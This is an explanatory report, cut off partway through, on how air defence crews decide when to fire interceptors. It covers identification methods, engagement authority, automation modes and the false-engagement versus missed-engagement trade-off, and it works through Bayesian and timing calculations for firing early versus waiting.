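# When a defensive system may fire: authority over interceptors, misidentified targets, and early versus late engagement

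## How a decision to fire an interceptor is made

Air defence protects people, ships, bases and cities against attack from the air. The attack may come from aircraft, drones, cruise missiles (which fly on wings) or ballistic missiles (which burn out early and then follow a curved path down). A defence system connects radars and other sensors to computers, human operators and weapons. The weapon is usually an interceptor, a missile or drone that flies out to destroy the incoming object, though some ships and bases also use fast-firing guns. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of twenty-eight air defence systems, cites a count of 89 countries that operate such systems.

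Before firing, a crew wants to know what an object is and whose it is, and it needs permission to shoot, all of which takes time while the object keeps flying. If the crew fires early, it acts on poor information and may hit a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a decoy. It learns more by waiting, but the object gets closer and the crew loses the chance of a second shot.

### From first detection to the last check

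A missile battery guarding an airfield near the coast might pick up a radar echo over the sea. This echo is a detection, and it shows only that something out there reflects radio waves. If later sweeps bring echoes from places that a single moving object could have reached, the computer links them into a track, the system's running record of that object's position, height, speed and course. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual of American joint doctrine, makes the same distinction between detections, which sensors supply, and tracks, which exist only after a machine or an operator has evaluated the detections.

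Next the crew, or its software, classifies the track by deciding what type of object it is, and identifies it by deciding whose it is. Meanwhile the computer works out a firing solution, which is a launch time and direction that would bring an interceptor to the object. The crew's decision time runs from the first usable solution until launch. Launch must come within the engagement window, the period in which an interceptor could still reach the object in time. Before the window closes, a person authorises the shot, or a permission given hours earlier takes effect.

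After launch, the ground radar in Patriot, the American system that defends against both aircraft and missiles, tracks both the target and the interceptor and guides the interceptor towards the target. Other interceptors home in using their own seekers. The crew can sometimes stop an interceptor in flight. Under the joint manual, "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" requires the crew to stop those as well if the equipment allows it.

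The last step is to assess whether the object broke up or is still coming. If there is enough time, a crew can fire once, check the result and fire again only if necessary. The joint manual recommends placing missile defences to allow this tactic, called shoot-look-shoot, because it saves interceptors. A crew with less time fires a salvo, several interceptors at one object, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.

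Military writers divide the sequence in different ways. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a systems engineering project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, uses six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It then divides the time that the incoming threat allows among those steps. The threat's speed and distance determine the total, so a minute spent on identification leaves a minute less for everything after it. *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, notes that a country may have only seconds to respond, depending on the kind of threat and how close it is.

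### What it is and whose it is

An older U.S. Army handbook lists target classification and target identification as separate functions of the Patriot radar, along with detection and tracking. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because the joint manual uses "classification" for the result of an identification.

The difference matters because a crew can answer one question correctly and still get the other wrong. If the battery's crew correctly identifies its track as a particular model of fighter jet, but both sides in the war fly that model, the crew still doesn't know whether to shoot. The U.S. Army (2020) notes in its air defence manual that, with more than 40,000 military aircraft in operation around the world, opposing forces may well field the same type, which makes identification even harder. The problem is more acute with small drones, since a hostile one may look just like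 the ones that friendly troops are flying nearby. A crew may also know that an object is hostile but not know whether it is a missile or a decoy.

The decision to fire also depends on what the object is there to do. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* describes three levels of combat identification, its term for knowing enough about an object to decide whether to fire: first whether it is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then what it intends to do. The third level can distinguish an attacker from an enemy transport that is only carrying wounded home, though both are foes at the first level.

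For some objects, knowing the type is nearly enough to tell whose it is. Friendly forces would have no reason to fire a ballistic missile at the battery's own airfield, and the joint manual says that the rules should normally allow a crew to engage ballistic and cruise missiles as soon as it detects them. This is sensible, but it depends heavily on correct classification. If the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew may never check whose it is.

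### Where an identity comes from

The best-known source is identification friend or foe, or IFF. The defender's equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should return the correct reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have broken down, or the pilot may have switched it off or loaded an old code. The defender's own interrogator can fail too. Airliners don't carry the military codes at all, though they usually broadcast civil signals that a defender with the right receiver can pick up. These problems are common enough that the list of radio code words the U.S. Marine Corps (2025) shares with the other American services includes "sour" for an invalid or missing reply to an IFF check, "spades" for a contact that shows none of the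 required codes, and "timecheck" for an instruction to check or change the code.

Data links such as Link 16, the military radio network that NATO forces use, let units share tracks and identities and let friendly aircraft report their own positions. Combining these reports can introduce errors. Two radars may place one aircraft at slightly different positions, so that it appears as two tracks. Reports also arrive late, after a fast object has moved on. McFeely and colleagues give much of their attention to another obstacle, countries withholding data. One ally may share with a second but not with a third, or pass on civil radar data but keep its military data to itself. The joint manual warns that even within a single force, not everyone on the network sees the same identity information, and it advises planners to limit the number of identity symbols to reduce confusion and friendly fire.

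Flight plans and corridors identify an aircraft by whether it follows set rules. Commanders reserve routes, heights and times for their own side. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it as friendly. The method needs no equipment on the aircraft, but a friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft or a bad navigation fix can stray from the route, and an enemy can fly along it. The joint manual suggests posting fighters to check returning strike aircraft in case enemies are following them home. It also describes a shortcut called formation assessment, in which a crew gives the identity of one aircraft to the others flying with it. The manual calls this "guilt by association" and acknowledges that it raises the risk both of shooting friends and of sparing enemies.

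Radar signature and radio emissions can reveal an aircraft's type at long range. The joint manual counts these techniques as positive identification, but an aircraft's type distinguishes friend from enemy only when the two sides fly different types. Small drones return a weak radar echo and give off little heat, so there may be little signature to identify them by.

Speed and course are always available, because the track contains them. They easily distinguish a ballistic missile from a helicopter, but they are much less useful for objects between these extremes. The drones that the US Army classifies by size as Group 3 fly below 18,000 feet and slower than 250 knots, as do many light aircraft. Course is also poor evidence of purpose, since an airport and a naval base may lie in the same direction.

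The remaining way to identify an aircraft is to look at it. A pilot, or someone watching a camera feed, can read its markings and see whether it is carrying bombs. But the pilot or camera has to be close, in decent light and weather, and a missile battery that waits for a fighter to do this gives up most of its missiles' range. The U.S. Air Force prefers electronic methods, which it considers faster and more reliable, and regards visual and procedural methods as less practical but sometimes necessary.

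### Permission to fire

Engagement authority is the right to order or permit fire at a particular object. American doctrine separates it from the authority to declare what an object is and from the authority to prepare to fire, for instance by pointing a radar at the object, so identifying an object doesn't authorise anyone to fire at it. Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it further down.

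How far down the chain of command the authority to fire is delegated depends on the target. In the joint manual's example, the smallest short-range units may decide on cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide on ballistic missiles, but the decision on enemy aircraft normally stays at a sector headquarters or higher. Missiles leave the least time to consult a headquarters, and mistakes about aircraft are the most likely to kill friendly forces or passengers. Under centralised control, a battery must ask permission to engage each track, while under decentralised control it goes ahead unless the headquarters intervenes.

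A standing order, the weapons control status, then sets how sure a unit must be:

- **Weapons free:** the unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** the unit may fire only at objects it has identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold:** the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ only in how they treat unidentified targets. On the same evidence, a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander can set different statuses for different areas, weapons and threats, so a battery may be free against ballistic missiles and tight against aircraft at the same time. The wider rules of engagement and the law also apply, whatever the status.

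### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

How much of this work a person does depends on the system's mode. In a manual mode, the operator picks the target, authorises the launch and manages the engagement. In a semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares the shot and a person approves it. In an automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets conditions people set beforehand, unless someone stops it. A human is usually said to be "in the loop" when nothing fires without approval, and "on the loop" when the system fires unless a person intervenes.

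Patriot shows why a single label for a whole system can mislead. The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual describes separate settings for engagement, which could be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which could be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore control firing while the software decided which targets were hostile. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, also has an automatic identification function. The joint manual says such functions reduce workload and save time when the sky is crowded, but risk friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and enemies being mistaken for friends.

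Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships at very short range, is at the highly automated end of the range. In automatic mode, it detects and fires by itself within limits set by its operators. Yet a British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with systems like Phalanx. In automatic mode, that could be true only if switching the mode on counts as authorisation.

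Bode and Watts, who favour new international law on human control of weapons, doubt that the distinction between being in the loop and on the loop holds under real time pressure. On their five-step scale, a person who only approves a target chosen by the machine is on the loop, because at machine speed approval amounts to a brief chance to object. Elsewhere in the same study, they use "in the loop" in its ordinary sense, for any operator who must approve the launch. Their point holds for an operator who has a few seconds and only the machine's own display to go on, but less well for one who has minutes and a second source of information.

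### Three uses of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" causes more confusion here than any other, because it has three meanings in common use.

In policy debates, an autonomous weapon system is one that selects and fires at targets by itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the American defence department's directive covers any system that can do this once someone has activated it, even if a supervising operator can override it. An air defence system in automatic mode fits that description.

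Engineers may also call an interceptor autonomous when it steers itself after launch. The directive classes "fire and forget" homing weapons as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, even though the missile guides itself there.

In air defence doctrine, autonomous operation means that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters. Its commander takes over full responsibility for firing, under the rules and weapons control status already in force, and a person may still approve every shot. "The battery was operating autonomously" can therefore mean either that a computer was firing without human control or that the crew had lost contact with headquarters.

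### The two errors

A crew can make two kinds of error. A false engagement is a shot at something that is not a threat, such as a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a harmless decoy. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat in time to stop it.

With a fixed amount of information, reducing mistaken shots at friendly aircraft tends to let more attackers through, and vice versa. For example, a crew might see slow tracks approaching a port, none of them answering IFF. Some are attack drones flying at 90 to 160 knots, the rest are friendly helicopters with dead transponders flying at 130 to 170 knots, and the crew knows only their speed. If it fires only at tracks slower than 130 knots, it spares every helicopter but lets the faster drones through. If it fires at everything up to 160 knots, it engages every drone but also many helicopters. Any limit in between, however carefully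 chosen, lets some drones through and engages some helicopters.

American doctrine openly accepts a trade-off between the risk of friendly fire and the risk of letting an attack through. According to the joint manual, centralised control makes units less likely to fire on friendly aircraft, while decentralised control makes them more likely to engage hostile aircraft as soon as they come within range. The manual also says that a commander who faces many simultaneous attacks, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, may have to accept less certain identification and more friendly fire so that no "leaker" gets through. An order to move from weapons tight to weapons free likewise accepts a higher risk of friendly fire to reduce the risk that an attack gets through.

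Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. At the port, a camera that could tell a helicopter from a winged drone would do this, and watching how each track behaves for two more minutes might too. But waiting leaves two minutes less to engage the drones, which cover about five miles in that time. Whether to wait depends on how fast the evidence is improving and how fast the chance of an intercept is falling, and a calculation can include both.

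## The choice to fire now or wait, as a calculation

The simplest version of the problem excludes the option to wait. A battery has one interceptor ready and one chance to use it, so the crew only has to compare the expected loss from firing with the expected loss from holding fire.

### The firing threshold

The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the object is hostile
- k, the kill probability, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target
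- H, the loss if a hostile object gets through
- F, the loss if the interceptor hits a friend
- c, the value of the interceptor itself

If the crew holds fire, its expected loss is pH. If it fires, it spends the interceptor whatever happens. It also suffers H if the object is hostile and the interceptor misses, and F if the object is friendly and the interceptor hits. The expected loss from firing is therefore

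c + p(1 − k)H + (1 − p)kF

Firing is the better choice when this is less than pH. Taking p(1 − k)H from both sides leaves c + (1 − p)kF < pkH, and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > (kF + c) / (k(H + F))

Take k = 0.8, H = 100 and c = 1. If the object might be a friendly aircraft, and losing that aircraft counts as four times as bad as letting an attacker through, then F = 400 and the threshold is 321/400, or about 0.80. If the object might instead be a decoy or a stray balloon, F = 0 and the threshold is 1/80, or about 0.01. A crew that thinks there is a 30% chance the object is hostile should therefore hold fire if it might be a friendly aircraft, but fire if the only alternative is a decoy or balloon. This is one reason a commander may set a battery to weapons free against ballistic missiles and weapons tight against aircraft.

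The kill probability has a small effect on the threshold. Halving it to 0.4 barely moves the threshold when F = 400, because the interceptor becomes less likely to hit friends as well as attackers. When F = 0, halving it doubles the threshold, but only from 1.25% to 2.5%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how a crew weighs the two errors from the certainty it requires. With the same k, H and c, a crew that requires 99% certainty is acting as if shooting down a friend were about 98 times as bad as letting an attacker through. That ratio may be right if the aircraft could be an airliner with 300 people on board, but it may be far too high if the attacker is heading for a crowded port.

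*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), by Ralston of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, applies similar reasoning to the step before firing, when a label is chosen for the track. It uses five labels running from "hostile" to "friend", of which only "hostile" would generally lead to an engagement. Each wrong label carries a penalty, and the best label is the one with the lowest expected penalty. Ralston describes these penalties as subjective judgements by commanders about a specific time and place. H and F are judgements of the same kind. They can't be calculated, but we can work out what a given firing rule implies about them.

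### What a scarce interceptor is worth

The value c represents what a battery gives up by firing an interceptor, which is not always the purchase price. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (Atkinson and Kress, 2025) puts that price at between 2 and 10 million dollars per interceptor, which may be a fair measure of c for a battery with full launchers and regular resupply. A battery that is running low gives up the chance to stop a later attacker when it fires.

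Suppose there is a chance r that the crew will later need this particular interceptor against a threat that is known to be real and as dangerous as the present one. Keeping the interceptor is then worth r × k × H, and this is the value of c if we ignore the purchase price. With k = 0.8, H = 100 and r = 0.25, c is 20. For a possible decoy, with F = 0, the threshold rises from about 0.01 to 0.25. The threshold equals r because everything else cancels when c = rkH is put into the formula. The crew should therefore fire at a possible decoy if the object is more likely to be real than the interceptor is to be needed later.

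Scarcity has much less effect when the object may be a friendly aircraft. With F = 400, raising c from 1 to 20 moves the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.85, because the possible loss of the aircraft already dominates the sum.

A commander rarely knows r. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004), a review of the mathematics of firing with feedback, describes a way to derive prices from the supply of shots. A computer starts with a trial price for each kind of shot, finds the best firing policy at those prices, and works out how many shots that policy would use. It then adjusts the prices until expected use matches supply, so nobody has to decide beforehand how many dollars a target is worth. However, use matches supply only on average. With hundreds of targets, the differences largely cancel out, but a single battery with a dozen interceptors could follow the policy exactly and still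 run out.

### How evidence accumulates

The crew's estimate of p changes as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that the object is hostile divided by the chance that it isn't. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often a hostile object would produce that evidence divided by how often a non-hostile one would.

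Ralston illustrates this with a made-up set of sensors, in which 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones fail to answer IFF. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 50% to 69%, still below the 80% threshold. If the data network also reports the aircraft as hostile, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, the chance rises to 90%.

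Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent. Ralston points out that an identity on the network may come from an earlier sighting by the same kind of sensor the crew is using. Using both would then count some of the evidence twice, and the crew would cross the threshold too soon.

The sequential test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, is a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The observer sets an upper and a lower limit and keeps looking while the odds lie between them. An air defence crew would fire if the odds that an object is hostile reached the upper limit, and treat it as friendly if they reached the lower one. The test saves time on clear-cut tracks, which need fewer looks than ambiguous ones.

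Suppose that a look indicates "hostile" three times out of four when the object is hostile and one time out of four when it is friendly. Each "hostile" look then triples the odds that the object is hostile, and each "friendly" look divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the probability passes the 0.80 threshold once "hostile" looks outnumber "friendly" ones by two. If the object is hostile, this takes about four looks on average, provided the crew doesn't first drop the track as friendly.

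### Why rare threats defeat accurate classifiers

Starting from even odds usually overstates the chance that a track is hostile, because most aircraft are not attacking. Suppose that a classifier is right 99% of the time about both hostile and friendly tracks, and that 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile. It correctly flags 99 of the hostile tracks, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 friendly ones, which is another 99, so half of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, about ten alarms in eleven are false, even with the same classifier accuracy. The 2003 Iraq war had this kind of imbalance, with friendly flights far outnumbering enemy missiles.

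Adding sensors helps less than it seems to. Ralston's example has four sources: IFF, visual observation, a technique that recognises aircraft types, and the data network. If all four indicate "hostile", their combined likelihood ratio is 270. The chance that the object is hostile is then 99.6% if half of all tracks are hostile, but only about 73% if 1% are, and at 73% a crew with F = 400 should still hold fire. On the same figures, only 2.7% of hostile aircraft would trigger all four indications, so a crew that required all four before firing would let nearly every attacker pass.

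Commanders usually write rules that require less. Ralston gives the example of engaging only if visual observation or type recognition indicates "hostile" and neither IFF nor the network indicates "friend". With his hypothetical sensors, this rule would engage 56% of hostile aircraft and only 1.7% of friendly ones. But if 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, it would fire at about 56 hostile aircraft and 172 friendly ones.

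Ralston's alternative is to rank all 54 possible combinations of sensor readings by likelihood ratio and allow fire on those above a chosen point in the list. Each cutoff gives a rule that no other rule can beat on both errors at once. The best cutoff depends on how serious each error is and on the share of tracks that are hostile. A raid can raise that share within minutes, so a rule that suited earlier conditions may become badly wrong.

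The sequential test has the same difficulty. If 1% of tracks are hostile, the crew needs six more "hostile" looks than "friendly" ones, compared with two more at even odds. Reaching that lead takes about twelve looks at a truly hostile object, three times as many as before, while the object keeps getting closer.

### When waiting is worth more than firing

The firing threshold compares firing now with never firing. A crew that still has time can also wait, and waiting can be the best of the three options even when p is well above the threshold.

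Suppose p = 0.9, with k = 0.8, H = 100, F = 400 and c = 1 as before. Never firing has an expected loss of 90. Firing now has an expected loss of 51, made up of 1 for the interceptor, 18 for attackers it misses and 32 for friends it hits. Now suppose a short wait would identify the object with certainty but reduce the kill probability to 0.6. The crew would then fire only at attackers, and the expected loss would fall to about 37. Waiting is worse than firing now if the later kill probability is below about 0.44.

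In general, a wait that settles the identity is worthwhile if

p × (drop in k) × H < (1 − p)(c + kF)

The left side is the extra damage from attackers that a later shot misses. The right side is what the crew saves by not shooting at friends. If the object can only be hostile or harmless, F = 0 and the right side falls to 0.1. Waiting is then the worse choice even if it lowers the kill probability by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. Waiting for identification is valuable mainly when a mistake would kill someone or when interceptors are scarce.

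Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and the attack may come before the next piece does. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) models this problem with a searcher who receives tips, some of them wrong, about where a target is hiding. After each tip, the searcher must decide whether to raid a location or wait for another tip. There is a penalty for raiding the wrong place and a separate one if the target attacks first. With two possible locations, the best policy is to raid once the chance of being right passes a threshold. The threshold falls as the attack becomes more harmful or more imminent. It never falls when the tips become more reliable, because better tips are more worth waiting for. If the attack is harmful or imminent enough, the searcher should act at once on whatever evidence there is.

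Their examples are manhunts and hostage rescues, and they say their model doesn't cover scheduled readings from sensors such as radar. The logic of the race applies to air defence, but the numbers don't. The simple threshold in their model also no longer holds with more than two locations. Similarly, when a crew has to choose among attacker, friend, airliner and decoy, the best moment to act may depend on which alternatives remain open as well as on the chance that the object is hostile.

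### A missile over the sea

The effect of a delay depends on geometry. Suppose a ship's radar first sees a sea-skimming missile at 27.6 km, about the distance at which a missile flying 5 m above the water comes over the horizon for a radar 20 m up. The missile flies at 300 m/s and would hit the ship 92 seconds later. The ship's interceptors fly at 900 m/s and can't intercept the missile within 5 km of the ship. After each interceptor reaches the missile, the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether it worked.

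If the crew fires 10 seconds after detection, the missile is 24.6 km away, and it and the interceptor close at 1,200 m/s. They meet 18.5 km from the ship, 30.5 seconds after detection. If the interceptor misses, the crew knows by 35.5 seconds and fires a second, which meets the missile at 12.7 km. If that misses too, a third can meet the missile at 8.4 km. If the third also misses, a fourth can leave at 69 seconds and meet the missile at 5.2 km, just outside the minimum range.

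If the crew waits 50 seconds and fires at 60 seconds, it gets one shot instead of four. The missile is 9.6 km away at launch, and the interceptor meets it at 7.2 km. The crew learns the result at 73 seconds, which is too late for another shot because an interceptor launched after 69.8 seconds would reach the missile inside 5 km.

The same arithmetic gives the latest moment for the first launch if the crew wants a given number of successive shots. With a kill probability of 0.8 for each shot:

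| First launch no later than | Successive shots available | Chance that the missile gets through | Average interceptors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 s | 4 | 0.16% | 1.25 |
| 36.9 s | 3 | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 55.7 s | 2 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 69.8 s | 1 | 20% | 1 |

Delaying the first launch adds little risk to the ship at first and much more later. A delay from 11.9 to 36.9 seconds gives the crew 25 more seconds of evidence and raises the chance of a hit on the ship by 0.64 percentage points. With H = 100 and F = 400, that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of shooting down a friend by at least 0.16 percentage points. Delaying the last 14 seconds, from 55.7 to 69.8, raises the chance of a hit by 16 percentage points, so it would have to reduce the chance of shooting down a friend by at least 4 percentage points.

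In the sequential test, the crew's starting odds affect how many shots it has left after looking. If each look takes 5 seconds, four looks take 20 seconds and leave time for three shots, while twelve take 60 seconds and leave time for only one.

A faster missile, at 900 m/s, allows only one shot even if the crew fires at the moment of detection, and the crew must take that shot within 19.6 seconds. If the kill probability stays the same, waiting until then does not reduce the chance of an intercept, but waiting any longer eliminates it. This time pressure is the usual argument for automation. Jones and colleagues simulated cases ranging from low stress, where people made the decisions, to high stress, where the machine made them.

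### Evidence that a faster computer can't hurry

Automation saves time only where people or computers cause the delay. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which neither caused it. A small drone flies in from the sea at 6 m/s towards a stretch of coast. The system can send its own drone to intercept it only after a radar and a radio-signal detector have both detected something, a camera has confirmed the detection, and a human supervisor has authorised the response.

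With the supervisor's delay set to zero, the system took an average of 12.2 seconds from the first detection to an authorised mission. The computer matched the radar and radio reports in less than a millisecond. Nearly all the remaining time passed while the drone flew from one sensor's coverage into the next. A microphone detected the drone first. Measured from that detection, the radio detector picked it up at 6.8 seconds, the radar at 10.9 seconds and the camera at 12 seconds.

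The 12.2-second figure depends partly on when the clock starts. Removing the microphone, which plays no part in confirmation, cut the time from first detection to mission to 5.4 seconds, although the system worked no faster. A more serious problem was the placement of the fixed camera, which never saw the drone when it came in from the rear or from far to the east. The system didn't confirm the threat in any of 40 such runs.

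The supervisor's time was limited as well. The system accepted authorisations that came 5 or 10 seconds after the threat was first confirmed. When the supervisor took 20 seconds, the authorisation came too late in all 20 runs, because the camera had lost sight of the drone and the confirmation had expired. The designers partly set this deadline themselves, since they chose how long a confirmation stays valid. A longer validity period would give the supervisor more time to think but would also let the system act on older evidence.

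Agreement among sensors is also a limited safeguard. When Borghoff and colleagues fed the system forged but consistent readings of a drone that didn't exist, it confirmed the drone as a threat every time, and only a supervisor's refusal prevented a mission.

### Salvo or shoot-look-shoot

A crew that waits can make up for lost shots by firing several interceptors at once. With a kill probability of 0.8, two interceptors both miss 4% of the time, whether the crew fires them together or one after the other. The salvo always uses two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot uses the second only if the first misses, for an average of 1.2. Glazebrook and Washburn make the same comparison for a kill probability of 0.9, where the averages are 2 and 1.1.

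Firing early can therefore save interceptors, but it may also waste them on things that aren't threats. Suppose 100 tracks approach, and some are attackers while the rest are harmless decoys. A crew that fires early at every track, using shoot-look-shoot, uses 120 interceptors on average. A crew that waits until it can tell them apart fires two interceptors in a salvo at each attacker and none at the decoys. Both let 4% of the attackers through. Firing early at everything uses fewer interceptors only if more than 60 of the 100 tracks are attackers.

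This result assumes that late identification is perfect, that the crew always knows whether a shot worked, and that interceptors hit decoys as easily as attackers. If decoys are so small that interceptors always miss them, early fire wastes two interceptors on each decoy, and the break-even share rises to about 71%. If late identification misclassifies one decoy in ten as an attacker, the share falls to about 56%. The calculation also counts only interceptors. If any of the "harmless" tracks might be an airliner, the firing threshold applies to each track separately, and no saving in interceptors justifies firing at every track.

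Salvos also make sense only if identification comes too late for a second shot, which for the missile over the sea means between 55.7 and 69.8 seconds. If the crew identifies the object earlier, it can use shoot-look-shoot against attackers alone, which uses fewer interceptors than either of the other plans. Counting interceptors alone undervalues early fire when the attackers are dangerous, because a crew that starts firing at 10 seconds has four shots available. Using all of them if necessary raises its average only from 1.2 to 1.25 interceptors and lets through one attacker in 625, compared with one in 25.

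### When the crew can't be sure that a shot worked

Shoot-look-shoot saves interceptors only if the look helps the crew tell whether the first shot destroyed the target. If the crew recognises only half of its kills, it fires an unnecessary second interceptor after each of the rest, and the average number fired per attacker rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Mistaking a miss for a kill is more dangerous. If the crew does this with one miss in ten, the share of attackers that get through rises from 4% to 5.6%.

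Glazebrook and Washburn use Bayes' rule to update the chance that a target is still alive after each shot and report. After one shot with a kill probability of 0.8, that chance is 20%. If the sensors are right nine times out of ten, a report of "destroyed" lowers it to 2.7% and a report of "still flying" raises it to 69%. Firing at wreckage wastes only an interceptor, so the threshold with F = 0 applies. When interceptors are plentiful, that threshold is 1.25%, so the crew should fire again even after a report of "destroyed". If scarcity has raised c to 20, the threshold is 25%, and the crew should fire again only after a report of "still flying".

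Looking to see whether a target is still alive may take time or tie up sensors. In one of Glazebrook and Washburn's worked examples, raising the chance that the target is alive changes the best action from shooting to looking. When the target is probably dead, the best policy is to fire one inexpensive shot and give the target no further attention. If it is somewhat more likely to be alive, the crew may need several more shots, so looking first becomes worthwhile.

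Research on unreliable assessment mostly began with weapons that attack ground targets. Manor and Kress (1997), in *Optimality of the greedy shooting strategy*, considered a shooter who sometimes gets confirmation of a kill and otherwise learns nothing. The best policy is always to take the shot with the highest immediate expected gain. If the targets are identical, this means firing next at whichever target has received the fewest shots, among those not known to be dead. Constantly switching between targets takes time, however. Aviv and Kress (1998), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of shoot–look–shoot tactics*, found simpler tactics that switch less often and do almost as well. Such tactics are even more useful to an air defence crew, because its targets are moving towards it while it switches.

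### Many attackers at once

In a raid, the defender must also decide how to divide a limited stock of interceptors among the attackers. Atkinson and Kress model a defender who faces attackers one after another and has up to three chances to fire at each. If the stock is large enough for the raid, the defender should use every chance, with small salvos first and larger ones last. With a kill probability of 0.8 and a limit of four interceptors per attacker, a single salvo uses all four. One shot followed, if necessary, by a salvo of three uses 1.6 on average, and a third chance to fire lowers the average to 1.28. Under all three plans, 0.16% of attackers get through. Most of the saving comes from the first look, meaning the first check on whether the attacker has been hit before firing again, and Atkinson and Kress conclude that paying for further looks may not be worthwhile.

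If attackers outnumber interceptors, the defender should instead never fire more than one interceptor at a time, because two that hit the same attacker stop only one attack. The defender accepts that some attackers will get through and tries to make each successful interceptor stop a different one.

Atkinson and Kress assume that every object is a threat and that the crew always knows whether an interceptor has hit. Their results therefore strongly support firing early at objects the crew has already identified as threats, but they do not support firing early to avoid identifying them.

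The attacker can also influence how many shots the defender gets. Atkinson and Kress consider an attacker who chooses how far away to launch. Launching from close in gives the defender fewer chances to fire, but it also makes the launch site easier to find and attack, which may reduce the number of missiles launched. Close range is usually better for the attacker if only a few missiles are lost this way. If most are lost, long range can be better, though neither range helps the attacker much against interceptors with a kill probability of 0.9.

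A defender who waits until there is time for only one salvo must allocate interceptors correctly the first time. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that spreading identical interceptors as evenly as possible over identical threats minimises the number missed. In its example, a defender with 21 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, faces 10 threats. Even spreading misses 3.7% of the threats, while assigning each interceptor at random misses 17.4%. Batteries that fire without coordinating may come closer to the random result, so a late salvo depends heavily on communication between them.

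It also depends on identification. If the same raid includes 10 decoys that the defender can't tell from the real threats, the 21 interceptors have to cover 20 objects. Nearly every object gets one interceptor instead of two, and the share of real threats that get through rises from 3.7% to about 19%, even with the best possible allocation.

### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations treat the kill probability as fixed and known to the crew. In practice it varies with range, and an early shot may be less likely to kill. In *Target Defense against Periodically Arriving Intruders*, a 2023 study of pursuit, the defender can see the intruder first. Engaging as early as possible is not the defender's best strategy, because the intruder may still have room to escape.

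A poor early shot can still be worth taking if interceptors are plentiful. Suppose the first shot at the sea-skimming missile has a kill probability of only 0.5, and the next three have 0.8 each. Compared with skipping the first shot, taking it halves the chance that the missile hits the ship, from 0.8% to 0.4%, and uses 0.38 more interceptors on average. With H = 100 and c = 1, the reduction in risk is worth 0.4 and the extra interceptors are worth 0.38, so the shot is barely worth taking. With c = 20, the extra interceptors are worth 7.6, and the crew should skip the first shot.

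The salvo models also assume that the defender can see every attacker. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, tested how much this matters by simulating defending drones that chase an attacking swarm. The defenders neutralised 99.9% of the attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6% when sensing was uncertain. The simulated defenders were always faster than the attackers and had secure communications, so a real defence might do worse.

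An attacker who knows how the defender calculates can also try to corrupt the inputs. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) analyses attackers who hide their top speed. The defender watches their movement and gradually rules out some speeds. If it wrongly rules out the true one, the attackers can exploit the mistake by speeding up. The ship's timetable has the same weakness. If the missile flies at 300 m/s for the first 50 seconds and then doubles its speed, the last useful moment to fire moves from 69.8 seconds to 57.1, and a crew that had planned to fire its only shot at 60 seconds would fire too late.

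## Models of missile interception: firing before the missile's course is known

The crew of a ship under attack by a sea-skimming missile can at least tell where the missile is heading, but the operators of a defence against long-range missiles may have to fire before they know this. Firing while the missile's engines are burning can stop it before any decoys come out, but the operators will have seen only the start of the flight. They can learn the course by waiting, but then have to find the warhead among the decoys.

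### The phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile flies under power for only three to five minutes. During this boost phase, its exhaust is bright enough for satellites to track, and its warheads and decoys are still packed together on top. The short ascent phase lasts from burnout until the missile releases the warheads and decoys. Everything then coasts through space for 20 minutes or more in the midcourse phase and re-enters the atmosphere in the terminal phase.

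Decoys work well in midcourse because space has no air to slow them, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The atmosphere separates the two on the way down, but a defence that waits that long can protect only a small area.

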